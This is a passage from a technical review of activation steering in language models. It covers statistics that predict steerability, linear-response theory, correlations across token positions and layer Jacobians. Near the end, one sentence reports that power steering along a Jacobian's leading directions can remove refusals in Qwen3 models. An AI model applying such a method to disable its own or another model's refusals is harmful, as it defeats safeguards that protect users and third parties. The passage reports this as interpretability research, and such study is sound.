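Some difference-of-means vectors steer well and others don't. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that success depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. Braun looked for the reason in the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about personality, ethics and potentially dangerous behaviour. Braun computed each vector from layer 13 activations on 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other prompts, measuring the outcome as the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

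On average the vectors worked, but about a third of the test prompts moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Two statistics of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work well on. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The other is how far apart the two sets of activations lie along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their averages divided by their typical standard deviation. Both had significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of prompts that moved the wrong way.

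Differences vary substantially from pair to pair, even in datasets where steering works. In the most steerable datasets, the average pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The average squared length of a difference equals the squared length of the steering vector plus the variance around it, so the vector accounts for at most about a quarter of the average squared length in the most steerable datasets and less than a sixteenth in the least steerable.

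Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Linear response could explain this. Each vector is the correct response to its own change in the prompts, so the vectors need not be parallel. To first order, two vectors have the same effect if they have the same dot product with the output's gradient, even if they point in very different directions.

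Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets on personality, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. Half of each dataset supplied the vector and the statistics, and the other half measured steerability, defined as the slope of the average logit difference against the multiplier on the vector. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

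$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-},$$

which divides the squared length of the vector by the total variance within the two sets. The table shows correlations with steerability, where each combination of dataset and layer is one observation.

| Statistic | Range across six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
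| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough to tell the two sets apart. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the pairs' differences occupy. Unlike the other predictors, intrinsic dimension correlated positively with steerability for truthfulness and safety but negatively for personality, and its correlation nearly vanished after controlling for layer. The signal-to-noise ratio also ranked layers within a dataset less well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 after controlling for dataset.

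To explain why these statistics work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known behaviour direction hidden among many others. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. But in this artificial data, the other directions have the same distribution in both sets, so the only source of error is the limited sample of 400 pairs. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem in real models. In Braun's experiment, the vector from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs for most datasets. The less steerable vectors needed more pairs to stabilise, but more data would not have made them steer well.

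Averaging can also discard directions that are useful for only one prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched activations from a model's written reasoning into runs without reasoning. For each question, they built a direction by comparing the activations that led to the right answer with those that didn't. Turning the prompt's last activation towards that direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent across 25 tasks, but averaging the directions over each task left accuracy at 46 per cent. Building the directions required interventions and the correct answers, so the gain isn't a prediction from unperturbed activations. An activation that leads to the right answer may also simply contain it.

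Some statistics use the model's weights as well as its activations. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied each model's final conversion from activations to tokens at earlier layers and measured how often it gave the right answer. This assumes, in effect, that the layers in between change nothing. Across 24 kinds of concept in five models, the best layer's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a lower figure from the same work, 0.78, for a pooled comparison within models.

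### How large the effect is

A statistic can rank vectors well without predicting how much any of them will change the output. The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement do not include the output. Doubling a model's unembedding vectors would double every logit difference and every steerability slope, but the activations at layer 13 would stay the same, and so would any statistic computed from them alone. The theorem's formula can account for the doubling because it includes $\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)$, the covariance of the activations with the output.

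One could calibrate the signal-to-noise ratio by fitting a line to vectors already tested. Even then, a correlation of 0.82 leaves a third of the variation in steerability unexplained, and one of 0.69 leaves about half.

Part of the correlation also comes from how the vectors were scaled. Both studies added the difference of means at its original length, so a multiplier of 1 meant a larger push for some behaviours than for others. When pairs disagree, their differences cancel, which shortens the vector and weakens its effect even if its direction is good. On the personality datasets, the squared length of the vector alone had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. In Qwen 3 4B, its correlation was higher than that of the signal-to-noise ratio (0.67 versus 0.58). In the two Llama models, the correlation for length was close to zero, while the correlations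 for the ratio were 0.65 and 0.70. Braun's result on prompts that move the wrong way is also harder to explain by length, because the length of a vector doesn't affect the sign of its effect for small pushes.

The link between separation and success poses a difficulty for linear response, which assumes small pushes. If the two sets are five standard deviations apart, adding the difference of means once moves each activation by five standard deviations of the variation within its own set. The vectors that work best at a multiplier of 1 are therefore those whose push least resembles a small fluctuation. Correlations within a set are little help in predicting the effect of such a push, and using correlations between the sets depends on the conditions in the mixing argument.

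The direction of an effect can also be harder to predict than its size. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examines how steering for one behaviour changes others. The size of the change depends largely on the affected behaviour, but whether that behaviour becomes stronger or weaker depends on the combination of steered and affected behaviours.

### Steering at natural size

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) directly tests whether a change in activations that occurs naturally between prompts has the same effect when imposed by hand. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. The correct version gave each example its right answer, and the shuffled version attached the same answers to the wrong examples. The natural change is the difference in the last token's activation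 between the two versions. The tasks were turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish, in Llama-3.1-8B.

They steered the shuffled prompts with a function vector, which averages the outputs of a few attention heads important for the task. At the strength that worked best in calibration, the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They measured how much each intervention raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. In the table, 1 is the gain from copying in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers.

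| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Average natural change, same length as full strength | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

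The first row is the most damaging to a prediction from correlations at a single site. That intervention reproduces the natural change exactly, yet it has almost no effect. The likely reason is that later layers keep reading the worked examples at earlier positions, which are still shuffled. A regression at the chosen site could not have revealed this. If a linear probe can read the label perfectly from $h$, then

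$$b\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\mathbb{E}[f\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid y=0],$$

so the regression attributes the whole difference in output to the activation at that site. Here it would have predicted roughly 1.

The function vector's tiny effect at natural size is consistent with either a weak linear response or no response. If the response were proportional to the vector's size, dividing the full-strength effects by 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama would give 0.007 and 0.032. The Qwen figure matches the measurement, and the Llama figure lies within the measurement's confidence interval, but both models' confidence intervals also include zero.

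Another test by Shih and colleagues suggests that the full-strength effect is mostly nonlinear. When they removed the part of the function vector that should affect the answer to first order, the effect barely changed, at 0.545 in Qwen and 0.796 in Llama. A different vector with the same first-order effect did almost nothing. They do not rely on this result because the vectors' lengths differed by more than the limit they had set in advance, though only by about one part in ten thousand.

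In Llama, the average natural change (a difference of means) had little effect, even when scaled to 26 times its normal length. In Qwen it worked, but so did a vector for an unrelated task. Neither result supports the idea that useful steering simply amplifies a natural fluctuation.

Some useful steering may therefore lie outside the range that a recording covers. The generalised relation has an exact form for large pushes, which reweights recorded activations by $p(h-d)/p(h)$. As with sampled text, it quickly becomes unusable as the push grows. For Gaussian activations, the average squared weight is $e^{k^2}$, where $k$ is the length of the push in units of natural variation. This is about 3 for $k=1$, 8,000 for $k=3$ and 70 billion for $k=5$. Beyond the recorded range, a prediction has to assume how the model behaves. We can't convert the factors of 77 and 26 into values of $k$, because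 they compare the push with the change between two versions of a prompt, and activations may vary much more than that across ordinary text.

Shih and colleagues chose settings where strong steering worked and tested only one task and layer per model, so natural-sized steering may work better in other settings. Braun used vectors with a multiplier of 1, which are shorter than the difference between activations in a typical pair. In the six most steerable datasets, these vectors raised the logit difference by 2 to 3 on average.

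A natural-sized change also worked in another experiment by Shih and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. In the main test, they supplied a correct record of the states up to one such bit. At that bit's token, they added the difference between the average activations for its two values, restricted to 16 directions, and left the token unchanged. The model then computed the next state from the edited bit in 80 per cent of cases for one set of rules and 91 per cent for another. Edits restricted to 16 random directions succeeded about 2 per cent of the time. When the model wrote the record itself, the edit worked in 66 and 90 per cent of the runs that were correct up to the edited token. The activation at one position held the information needed for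 the next step, so adding the difference of means had nearly the same effect as a real change in the state.

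## Token positions: correlations over distance and the delayed response

The theorem also predicts how the effect of a push fades with time. Token position is the closest counterpart of time in a language model, so we can ask whether correlations between activations at different tokens predict how a push at one token affects later ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured such correlations and left the effect of pushes for later work. They don't expect a fluctuation-response relation to hold a priori, because a transformer's activations are not an equilibrium system.

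### How activations correlate across tokens

For each layer $\ell$, Cagnetta and Acevedo define the autocorrelation

$$c_\ell(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_T\big],$$

where $T$ is the last token of a text and $\tau$ is the distance back from it. The vector $\phi_t$ is the activation at position $t$, minus the average activation at that position and rescaled so that its average squared length is 1. The autocorrelation is therefore 1 at distance zero, and it is 0 wherever the two activations are uncorrelated.

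The measurements used two collections of English text, WikiText and The Pile, and five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. In the shallowest layers, the correlation between token positions faded within a few tokens. It was larger at every distance in deeper layers, although this pattern was less consistent in Pythia. In the deepest layers, the correlation levelled off and stayed flat across the rest of the text.

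Their explanation is that deeper layers encode more abstract properties, which stay the same for longer. To test it, they counted how many tokens in a row each sparse autoencoder feature stayed active. Across the layers of each model, the median run length correlated at 0.50 to 0.93 with the autocorrelation summed over all distances. This is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate across layers.

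Their experiment with artificial text is more convincing. They generated strings of 32 tokens from a tree, in which each hidden symbol produces two symbols at the level below, and trained a five-layer transformer on them. The autocorrelation in its third and fourth layers fell in steps, at the distances where the stretch of text produced by a hidden symbol ended. In layer 3 it dropped by a factor of 24 between distances 7 and 8.

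### What the summed autocorrelation predicts

Cagnetta and Acevedo note that a sum such as $\chi_\ell=\sum_\tau c_\ell(\tau)$ is called a susceptibility in equilibrium statistical mechanics. In a magnet, the sum of one spin's correlations with all the spins equals, up to a factor of temperature, that spin's response to a weak field applied to the whole magnet.

The static form of the theorem gives $\chi_\ell$ a similar meaning for a language model, without assuming equilibrium. Multiplying the probability of each text by $e^{\varepsilon g\cdot\sum_t\phi_t}$, where $g$ is a direction of length one, makes texts whose activations point along $g$ more common. This is a tilt, so the average activation at the last token moves along $g$ at a rate equal to the sum of the covariances along $g$. Averaged over all directions, the rate is $\chi_\ell$ divided by the number of coordinates.

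So $\chi_\ell$ is a susceptibility to a change in the mix of input texts. Steering changes an activation while the text stays fixed, and $\chi_\ell$ does not predict the effect of that change.

### Removing a persistent feature

Cagnetta and Acevedo also ablated features, which might look like a measurement of the response. They took long stretches of text in which a feature stayed active, removed the feature's direction from every activation except the last, and recalculated the correlation with the last one. The table shows how much the average correlation fell, with ranges covering the two text collections.

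| Model | One persistent feature removed | All active features removed | One active but short-lived feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2–3.9% | 59–68% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0–3.2% | 53% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2–4.4% | 64–68% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8–7.3% | 66–68% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2–13.3% | 44–60% | 0.7% |

The experiment edited the recorded vectors and kept the last activation fixed, so later activations could not respond to the edit. If $w$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, removing it from $\phi_t$ lowers the dot product with the last activation $\phi_e$ by exactly $(\phi_t\cdot w)(\phi_e\cdot w)$. The experiment therefore measures how much of the correlation lies along $w$. Part of the contrast with short-lived features also comes from a difference in size. In Gemma 2 9B, the persistent feature accounted for a median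 of 1.2 per cent of an activation's squared length, compared with 0.29 per cent for the short-lived one.

### No reverse steps and no fixed statistics

When a language model generates text, its state is the text so far and the activations it has stored for that text. Each step only adds a token, so the reverse transitions that detailed balance requires never happen, and only the generalised relation can apply.

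The statistics also change over the course of a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured activations from two language models on The Pile and found that the autocorrelation at a given distance depended on the position in the text. The number of dimensions the activations occupied also rose steadily through the text. Neither happened in an artificial signal they built to be stationary.

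Drift is fairly easy to handle by estimating a separate covariance for each pair of positions, as long as all the texts come from one population. Averaging over every pair of tokens 20 apart would be riskier, since the effect of a push may depend on what lies between them. Liu and Ding, in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, compared predictions made from the last few words with predictions made from the full context. The information lost by ignoring earlier words shrank gradually as the window of recent words grew, then dropped sharply when the window reached the start of the sentence. Two tokens 20 apart may therefore influence each other more if they are in the same sentence.

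### A shared topic

The biggest obstacle is a common cause, like the variable that drove the other two in the simulation by Baldovin and colleagues. In a text, the common cause could be the topic. Suppose the activation at each position is a single number,

$$a_t=z+n_t,$$

where $z$ is the topic, the same throughout a text, and $n_t$ is independent noise with the same variance as $z$. The correlation between any two positions is 0.5, however far apart they are. But adding 1 to $a_t$ changes neither the topic nor the noise elsewhere, so the response at every later position is zero.

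The Gaussian formula $C(\tau)\,C(0)^{-1}$, applied to one earlier position, predicts a response of 0.5. Regressing on $k$ earlier positions gives each a coefficient of $1/(k+1)$, which spreads the error across them but doesn't remove it.

| Variables in the regression | Predicted effect of pushing one position by 1 | Predicted effect of pushing all of them by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 earlier position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
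| 9 earlier positions | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99 earlier positions | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 99 earlier positions and the topic | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters because experimenters often steer at every token. A regression on 99 positions looks almost right for a push at one token, but it predicts that steering at all 99 positions will move the next activation by nearly the full amount.

Real activations contain a substantial component of this kind. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text for Gemma 2 2B, the autocorrelation no longer depended on distance but stayed at a plateau, which was higher in deeper layers. Apart from a small correction for text length, the plateau's height equals the average squared norm of a text's mean activation. Subtracting each text's mean activation removed the plateau.

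Token order still affected how long features stayed active. In the original order, the average run of an active feature rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones, but after shuffling it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. Subtracting the mean also raised the correlation across layers between summed autocorrelation and average run length in this model, from 0.86 to 0.94. So the flat tail reflects differences between documents, while the rest of the autocorrelation depends on token order.

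Subtracting the mean removes only causes that last for the whole text. Two tokens in the same quotation or list still share a cause, so the autocorrelation still does not predict the response. The mean also includes the tokens after the push, so subtracting it could remove part of a real, long-lasting effect.

### Within one layer the response is zero

Attention in each layer of a transformer reads the output of the layer below, so a vector added to one layer's output can reach later tokens only through the layers above. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) uses this fact to show that changing the last layer's output at earlier tokens cannot affect the answer if the text is fixed.

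If we push the output of layer 12 at one token and keep the text fixed, the output of layer 12 at every later token stays exactly the same. The autocorrelation $c_\ell(\tau)$ compares activations from the same layer, so at every distance above zero it comes entirely from common causes, namely the tokens and the layers below.

Cagnetta and Acevedo found an autocorrelation of about 0.066 at every distance in the fourth layer of their small transformer before training. Attention is nearly uniform at that stage, so the activations at any two positions are correlated because they contain averages over many of the same earlier tokens.

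A correlation between activations at different layers may or may not reflect transmission from one to the other. In the trained network, the hidden symbol that governs tokens 17 to 24 accounts for 90 per cent of the variance of the layer 3 activation at token 24. The layer 4 activation at token 31 still weakly encodes that symbol. Layer 4 might have copied it from token 24, or the network might have recomputed it from the original tokens. Either could produce the same correlation, but steering at token 24 would change the later activation only if layer 4 had copied the symbol from there.

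### A test of the delayed response

No published experiment appears to have compared lagged correlations in a language model with the response to a small push at an earlier token. The test would go as follows. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a token $t$ for the push, and a later layer $m$ and a later token $t+\tau$ for the measurement. From ordinary runs, calculate

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h^{(m)}_{t+\tau},\,h^{(\ell)}_{t}\big)\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(h^{(\ell)}_{t}\big)^{-1}d,$$

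which is the change predicted for a small push $d$. This is the quasi-Gaussian formula from climate science without the sum over lags. Then run the same texts with $d$ added at token $t$ and again with $d$ subtracted, and take half the average difference at the later token.

Measuring at the same layer as the push is a useful control because the true response there is zero. Any response the formula predicts must therefore be due to common causes.

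The prediction should improve if the regression includes the layer $\ell$ activations at every position up to and including $t+\tau$, and the experimenter then reads off the coefficients for token $t$. On fixed text, everything that influences a later layer passes through those activations, so there are no hidden variables. Nobody could make such a complete recording of a brain. If this version also failed despite enough data, the likely causes would be non-Gaussian activations or steering in a direction that the recordings don't cover. Di Antonio and Vinci (2024), in *Non-linear correlations underlie linear response and causality*, show that adding suitable functions of a nonlinear system's variables can restore a simple relation between correlation and response. Adding such functions to the regression would be worth trying next.

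Cagnetta and Acevedo's small transformer would be a good place to start. Its 31 token positions with 768 coordinates each give a covariance matrix with about 570 million entries, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Cagnetta and Acevedo have already calculated activation statistics from 33 million strings. The hidden symbols are also known, so an experimenter could check which ones cause the errors. The first two positions would have to be left out because only 32 different activations can occur at the first and 256 at the second, so most directions there never vary.

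Another useful experiment would compare a persistent feature with a short-lived one, using pushes of equal size. If persistence reflects copying from token to token, a push along the persistent feature should last longer. The results should be reported separately for each distance because, as Baldovin and colleagues point out, responses of opposite sign can cancel when summed.

The injection method is standard. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes adding a vector to every token of one sentence in a list, in the 64-layer model OLMo 3 32B, and then reading the model's answer at the end of the prompt. Here, the experimenter would add a smaller vector to a single token and record the later activations.

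### Responses to a changed word

An older experiment measured a delayed response by distance and layer, using words instead of vectors. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, took passages of 600 words, replaced one word with another plausible one, and recorded how much each coordinate of the later activations in GPT-2 changed. They fitted the change at distance $\Delta$, relative to the change at the replaced word, with

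$$c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The first term decays slowly with distance and the second quickly. The weight $c$ of the slow term rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh, and both terms decayed more slowly in deeper layers. Effects therefore reached further in deeper layers, as they also did in LLaMA. In an untrained network, the response hardly depended on distance.

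This pattern resembles the autocorrelations, which also reach further in deeper layers and are flat before training. The resemblance suggests that the two may be related but doesn't establish it. A new word is a large change that enters at the bottom of the network, so all the layers can pass it on, and the deeper ones have had more chances to do so. Skrill and Norman-Haignere also averaged the size of the changes, ignoring their sign, whereas linear response predicts an average in which positive and negative changes cancel.

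They also found that, in deeper layers, a replaced word had noticeably less effect once the next sentence had begun, even though they had removed all punctuation and capital letters.

### Fixed text and free generation

Everything so far assumes that the later tokens stay the same. When the model writes freely, a push at one token can change the next word, and all later activations then depend on that word. For a small push just before the next token, the average change in a later quantity $f$ is approximately

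$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\;\approx\;\text{change with the text fixed}\;+\;\sum_y \Delta p(y)\;\mathbb{E}[f\mid y],$$

where $\Delta p(y)$ is the change in the probability that the next token is $y$. Later tokens add similar terms if the push still affects their probabilities.

Suppose a push raises the probability that an answer starts with "Sorry" by one percentage point. If 90 per cent of answers that start this way are still refusals 100 tokens later, compared with 10 per cent of other answers, the push raises the refusal rate at that point by 0.8 percentage points, even if its effect on fixed text vanishes after one token. The response may therefore hardly fade with distance in free generation.

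In The Pile, a person wrote the next word, so the model's activation had no influence on it, and correlations measured on such text carry no information about this second route. Predicting the response during free generation would require recording activations on text sampled from the model itself.

Later tokens depend on both the pushed activation and the layers below it, so a complete regression would have to include those lower layers. But the lower layers fully determine the unperturbed activation, which leaves no independent variation from which to estimate its effect. The exact covariance for sampled text avoids this problem by using the score with respect to the steering strength, which requires a derivative through the model.

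Some results suggest that the two responses differ greatly. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B away from double-checking its work by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, about 70 per cent of the way through the layers. The vector had the same norm as the activation. On the GSM8K set of mathematics questions, this shortened the model's output by 45.8 per cent.

Vitenko then ran 789 answers written under steering, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model with and without the vector, keeping the text fixed. For tokens directly after a steered break, the probability typically changed by a factor of 793. For all other tokens, the median ratio of the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. So even a very large push had little delayed effect on fixed text. However, Vitenko measured token probabilities, not activations, and added the vector fairly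 late in the network, which left few layers to carry its effect to other tokens. A push in an earlier layer might last longer.

In free generation, steering at a single token can have lasting effects. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last prompt token in four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. This often achieved much of the effect of steering throughout the answer, and it could influence the format of the final answer even after a long stretch of reasoning. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering.

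These pushes may have been large, because steering at a single token usually takes more strength. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum strength was 10 to 16 times higher for steering only the last prompt token than for steering all the prompt tokens.

Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't distinguish a lasting change in the model's internal state from an effect of the words it has already written. Vitenko's method could separate the two. If the model keeps refusing after an experimenter removes the steering but leaves "Sorry" in place, the written word is enough to sustain the refusal.

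## Layer Jacobians: measuring the response to a small push directly

Anyone with a language model's weights can calculate its response to a small push, because the model is a chain of functions that a computer can differentiate. Neuroscientists can't do this for a living brain. The open questions for language models are how well a calculation on one prompt applies to other prompts, and what correlations are still useful for.

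### From one layer to a later one

Let $h_k$ be the residual stream at layer $k$ and one token position. If we add a small vector $\delta$ to it, $h_{k+1}$ changes by about $A_k\delta$, where the Jacobian $A_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $k+1$ with respect to layer $k$. The next layer multiplies that change by its own Jacobian, and so on. A steering vector $d$ added at layer $\ell$ therefore changes layer $m$, at the same position, by

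$$\delta h_m\approx A_{m-1}\cdots A_{\ell+1}A_\ell\,d=J\,d.$$

Attention also carries the change to later tokens, so each pair of positions has its own $J$.

With 4,000 coordinates, $J$ has 16 million entries, but we rarely need to calculate them all. One pass through the model gives $Jd$, the effect of a single steering vector on every coordinate of the later layer. A backward pass gives $J^{\top}u$, the gradient of a single output $u\cdot h_m$, and the dot product of this gradient with any steering vector predicts that vector's effect on that output. Guo and colleagues used such gradients, and the predictions matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly.

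Averaging $J$ over prompts gives the average response to a small push, which is the quantity that the generalised relation extracts from correlations. This average can hide large differences between prompts. If a push raises an output by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average response is zero, which is correct for the whole collection but useless to someone who wants to steer one prompt.

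*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes a "detached" Jacobian, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the gates inside each layer fixed at their values for one input. Multiplying this matrix by that input reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. But the matrix is not the true derivative, so it does not describe the model's response to a small push, and it does not reproduce the output for neighbouring inputs.

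Normalisation, which divides an activation by its own size, shows why. In one dimension it is the function $x/|x|$, which equals 1 for every positive $x$. At $x=4$, freezing the denominator at 4 gives a slope of 0.25, and $0.25\times4$ gives the correct output of 1. But the true slope is 0, because a small change in $x$ doesn't change the output.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used average Jacobians to find out which words an activation disposes a model to say. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

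$$J_\ell=\Big\langle\,\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}\big/\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}\,\Big\rangle,$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The angle brackets stand for an average over the position $t$ of the push, every position $t'$ from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with the use that the prompt happens to make of it, and they average to isolate the general tendency. Their method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into scores for tokens, as the model does at its last layer.

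Each token $y$ also has its own direction at layer $\ell$, $v_y=J_\ell^{\top}\gamma_y$, where $\gamma_y$ is the token's unembedding vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that $v_y$ is exactly the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts, because the average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average. Ignoring the final normalisation, a small push along $v_y$ raises the token's average logit more than a push of the same length in any other direction.

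Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes reading "soccer" from an activation just before the model names soccer as "just a correlation". To test for causal effects, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation lay along two tokens' directions, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the intended new answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent each for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

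Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". They compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer.

They also tested vectors built without the lens. For each concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts, much as for an ordinary steering vector. They then split each difference into a combination of lens directions and a remainder. The lens directions accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance for the two-step questions, and 6 to 7 per cent in a second experiment, in which the model chose an item from a category before naming it.

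| What the experimenters swapped | Two-step questions: new answer came first | Naming an item: new item in the top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two words' own lens directions | 60% | 88% |
| The lens part of the difference of means | 61% | 59% |
| The remainder | 28% | 5% |
| The remainder, with the lens components held at their usual values | 6% | 0% |

The two-step questions are the better evidence, because lens directions are defined by their effect on the model's words and so should be expected to change which item it names. Most of each difference of means had little effect by itself, which is a reason for caution about steering vectors made from averages. The swaps covered every token and a band of layers, so they were not small pushes. The results show that the directions have causal effects, but they don't test whether $J_\ell$ predicts the size of those effects.

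The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens. Because it uses fixed text, it leaves out any effect a push has by changing the next word.

The response is also spread unevenly over the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, and the concentration increased with depth. The strong pairs were either close together or involved a few special positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the largest Jacobians improved its readings. An average over all later positions is therefore a poor guide to how far a push at one particular token will reach.

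### How stable the response is across prompts

If the Jacobian hardly changed from prompt to prompt, one calculation would be enough for every prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compared Jacobians of single layers, varying only the last token's activation.

Their measure uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions they map to, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the amounts of stretching. For two Jacobians $W$ and $X$, they kept the $m$ largest singular values and calculated

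$$\mathrm{sim}_m(W,X)=\frac{\big\lVert(U_W\Sigma_W)^{\top}\,U_X\Sigma_X\big\rVert_*}{\lVert\Sigma_W\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_X\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator adds up the singular values of the matrix inside it, and each factor in the denominator is the square root of a sum of squared singular values. The score is 1 if the two sets of strongest output directions match and have the same relative strengths, and 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. Random orthogonal matrices provide a baseline for agreement by chance, and they score low when $m$ is much smaller than the number of coordinates.

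Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For prompts about different concepts, the similarity between Jacobians reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was more consistent across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Three other models of up to 8 billion parameters gave similar results. When they mixed code with Japanese text or with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, Jacobians agreed more within each type of prompt than between types, but there was still some agreement between types.

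The similarity formula contains $U$ and $\Sigma$ but not $V$, so it compares the directions of large responses, not the pushes that cause them. It also ignores sign, so a matrix $J$ and its negative $-J$ have a similarity of 1 even though every push has opposite effects under the two. A steering vector can therefore have substantially different effects on different prompts even when the similarity is 0.8.

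Differences between prompts can also compound over many layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, calculated Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four open models. They found that the singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians, and they warn that the average need not behave like any of the matrices that went into it.

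### Steering along the leading directions

A Jacobian also identifies the pushes to which a model is most sensitive. Among all vectors of length one, $\lVert Jv\rVert$ is largest for the first column of $V$. Power iteration finds this vector without writing out the matrix. It starts with a random $v$, multiplies it by $J$ and then by $J^{\top}$, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. A few rounds are usually enough. The method does not determine the sign of $v$, so an experimenter has to try both directions.

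Steering with these vectors is called power steering. In Qwen3 models, it can remove a refusal or make a base model work through arithmetic step by step. But some of these pushes have about a third of the residual stream's norm, which is too large to test the linear prediction. Also, the direction with the largest linear response doesn't always change the next-token probabilities most.

Power steering uses the Jacobian for one prompt or a few, whereas the Jacobian lens uses an averaged matrix. Ostrow and colleagues show that the leading direction of this matrix maximises the product of the response's average size, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across prompts. A direction with large but contradictory effects therefore scores low.

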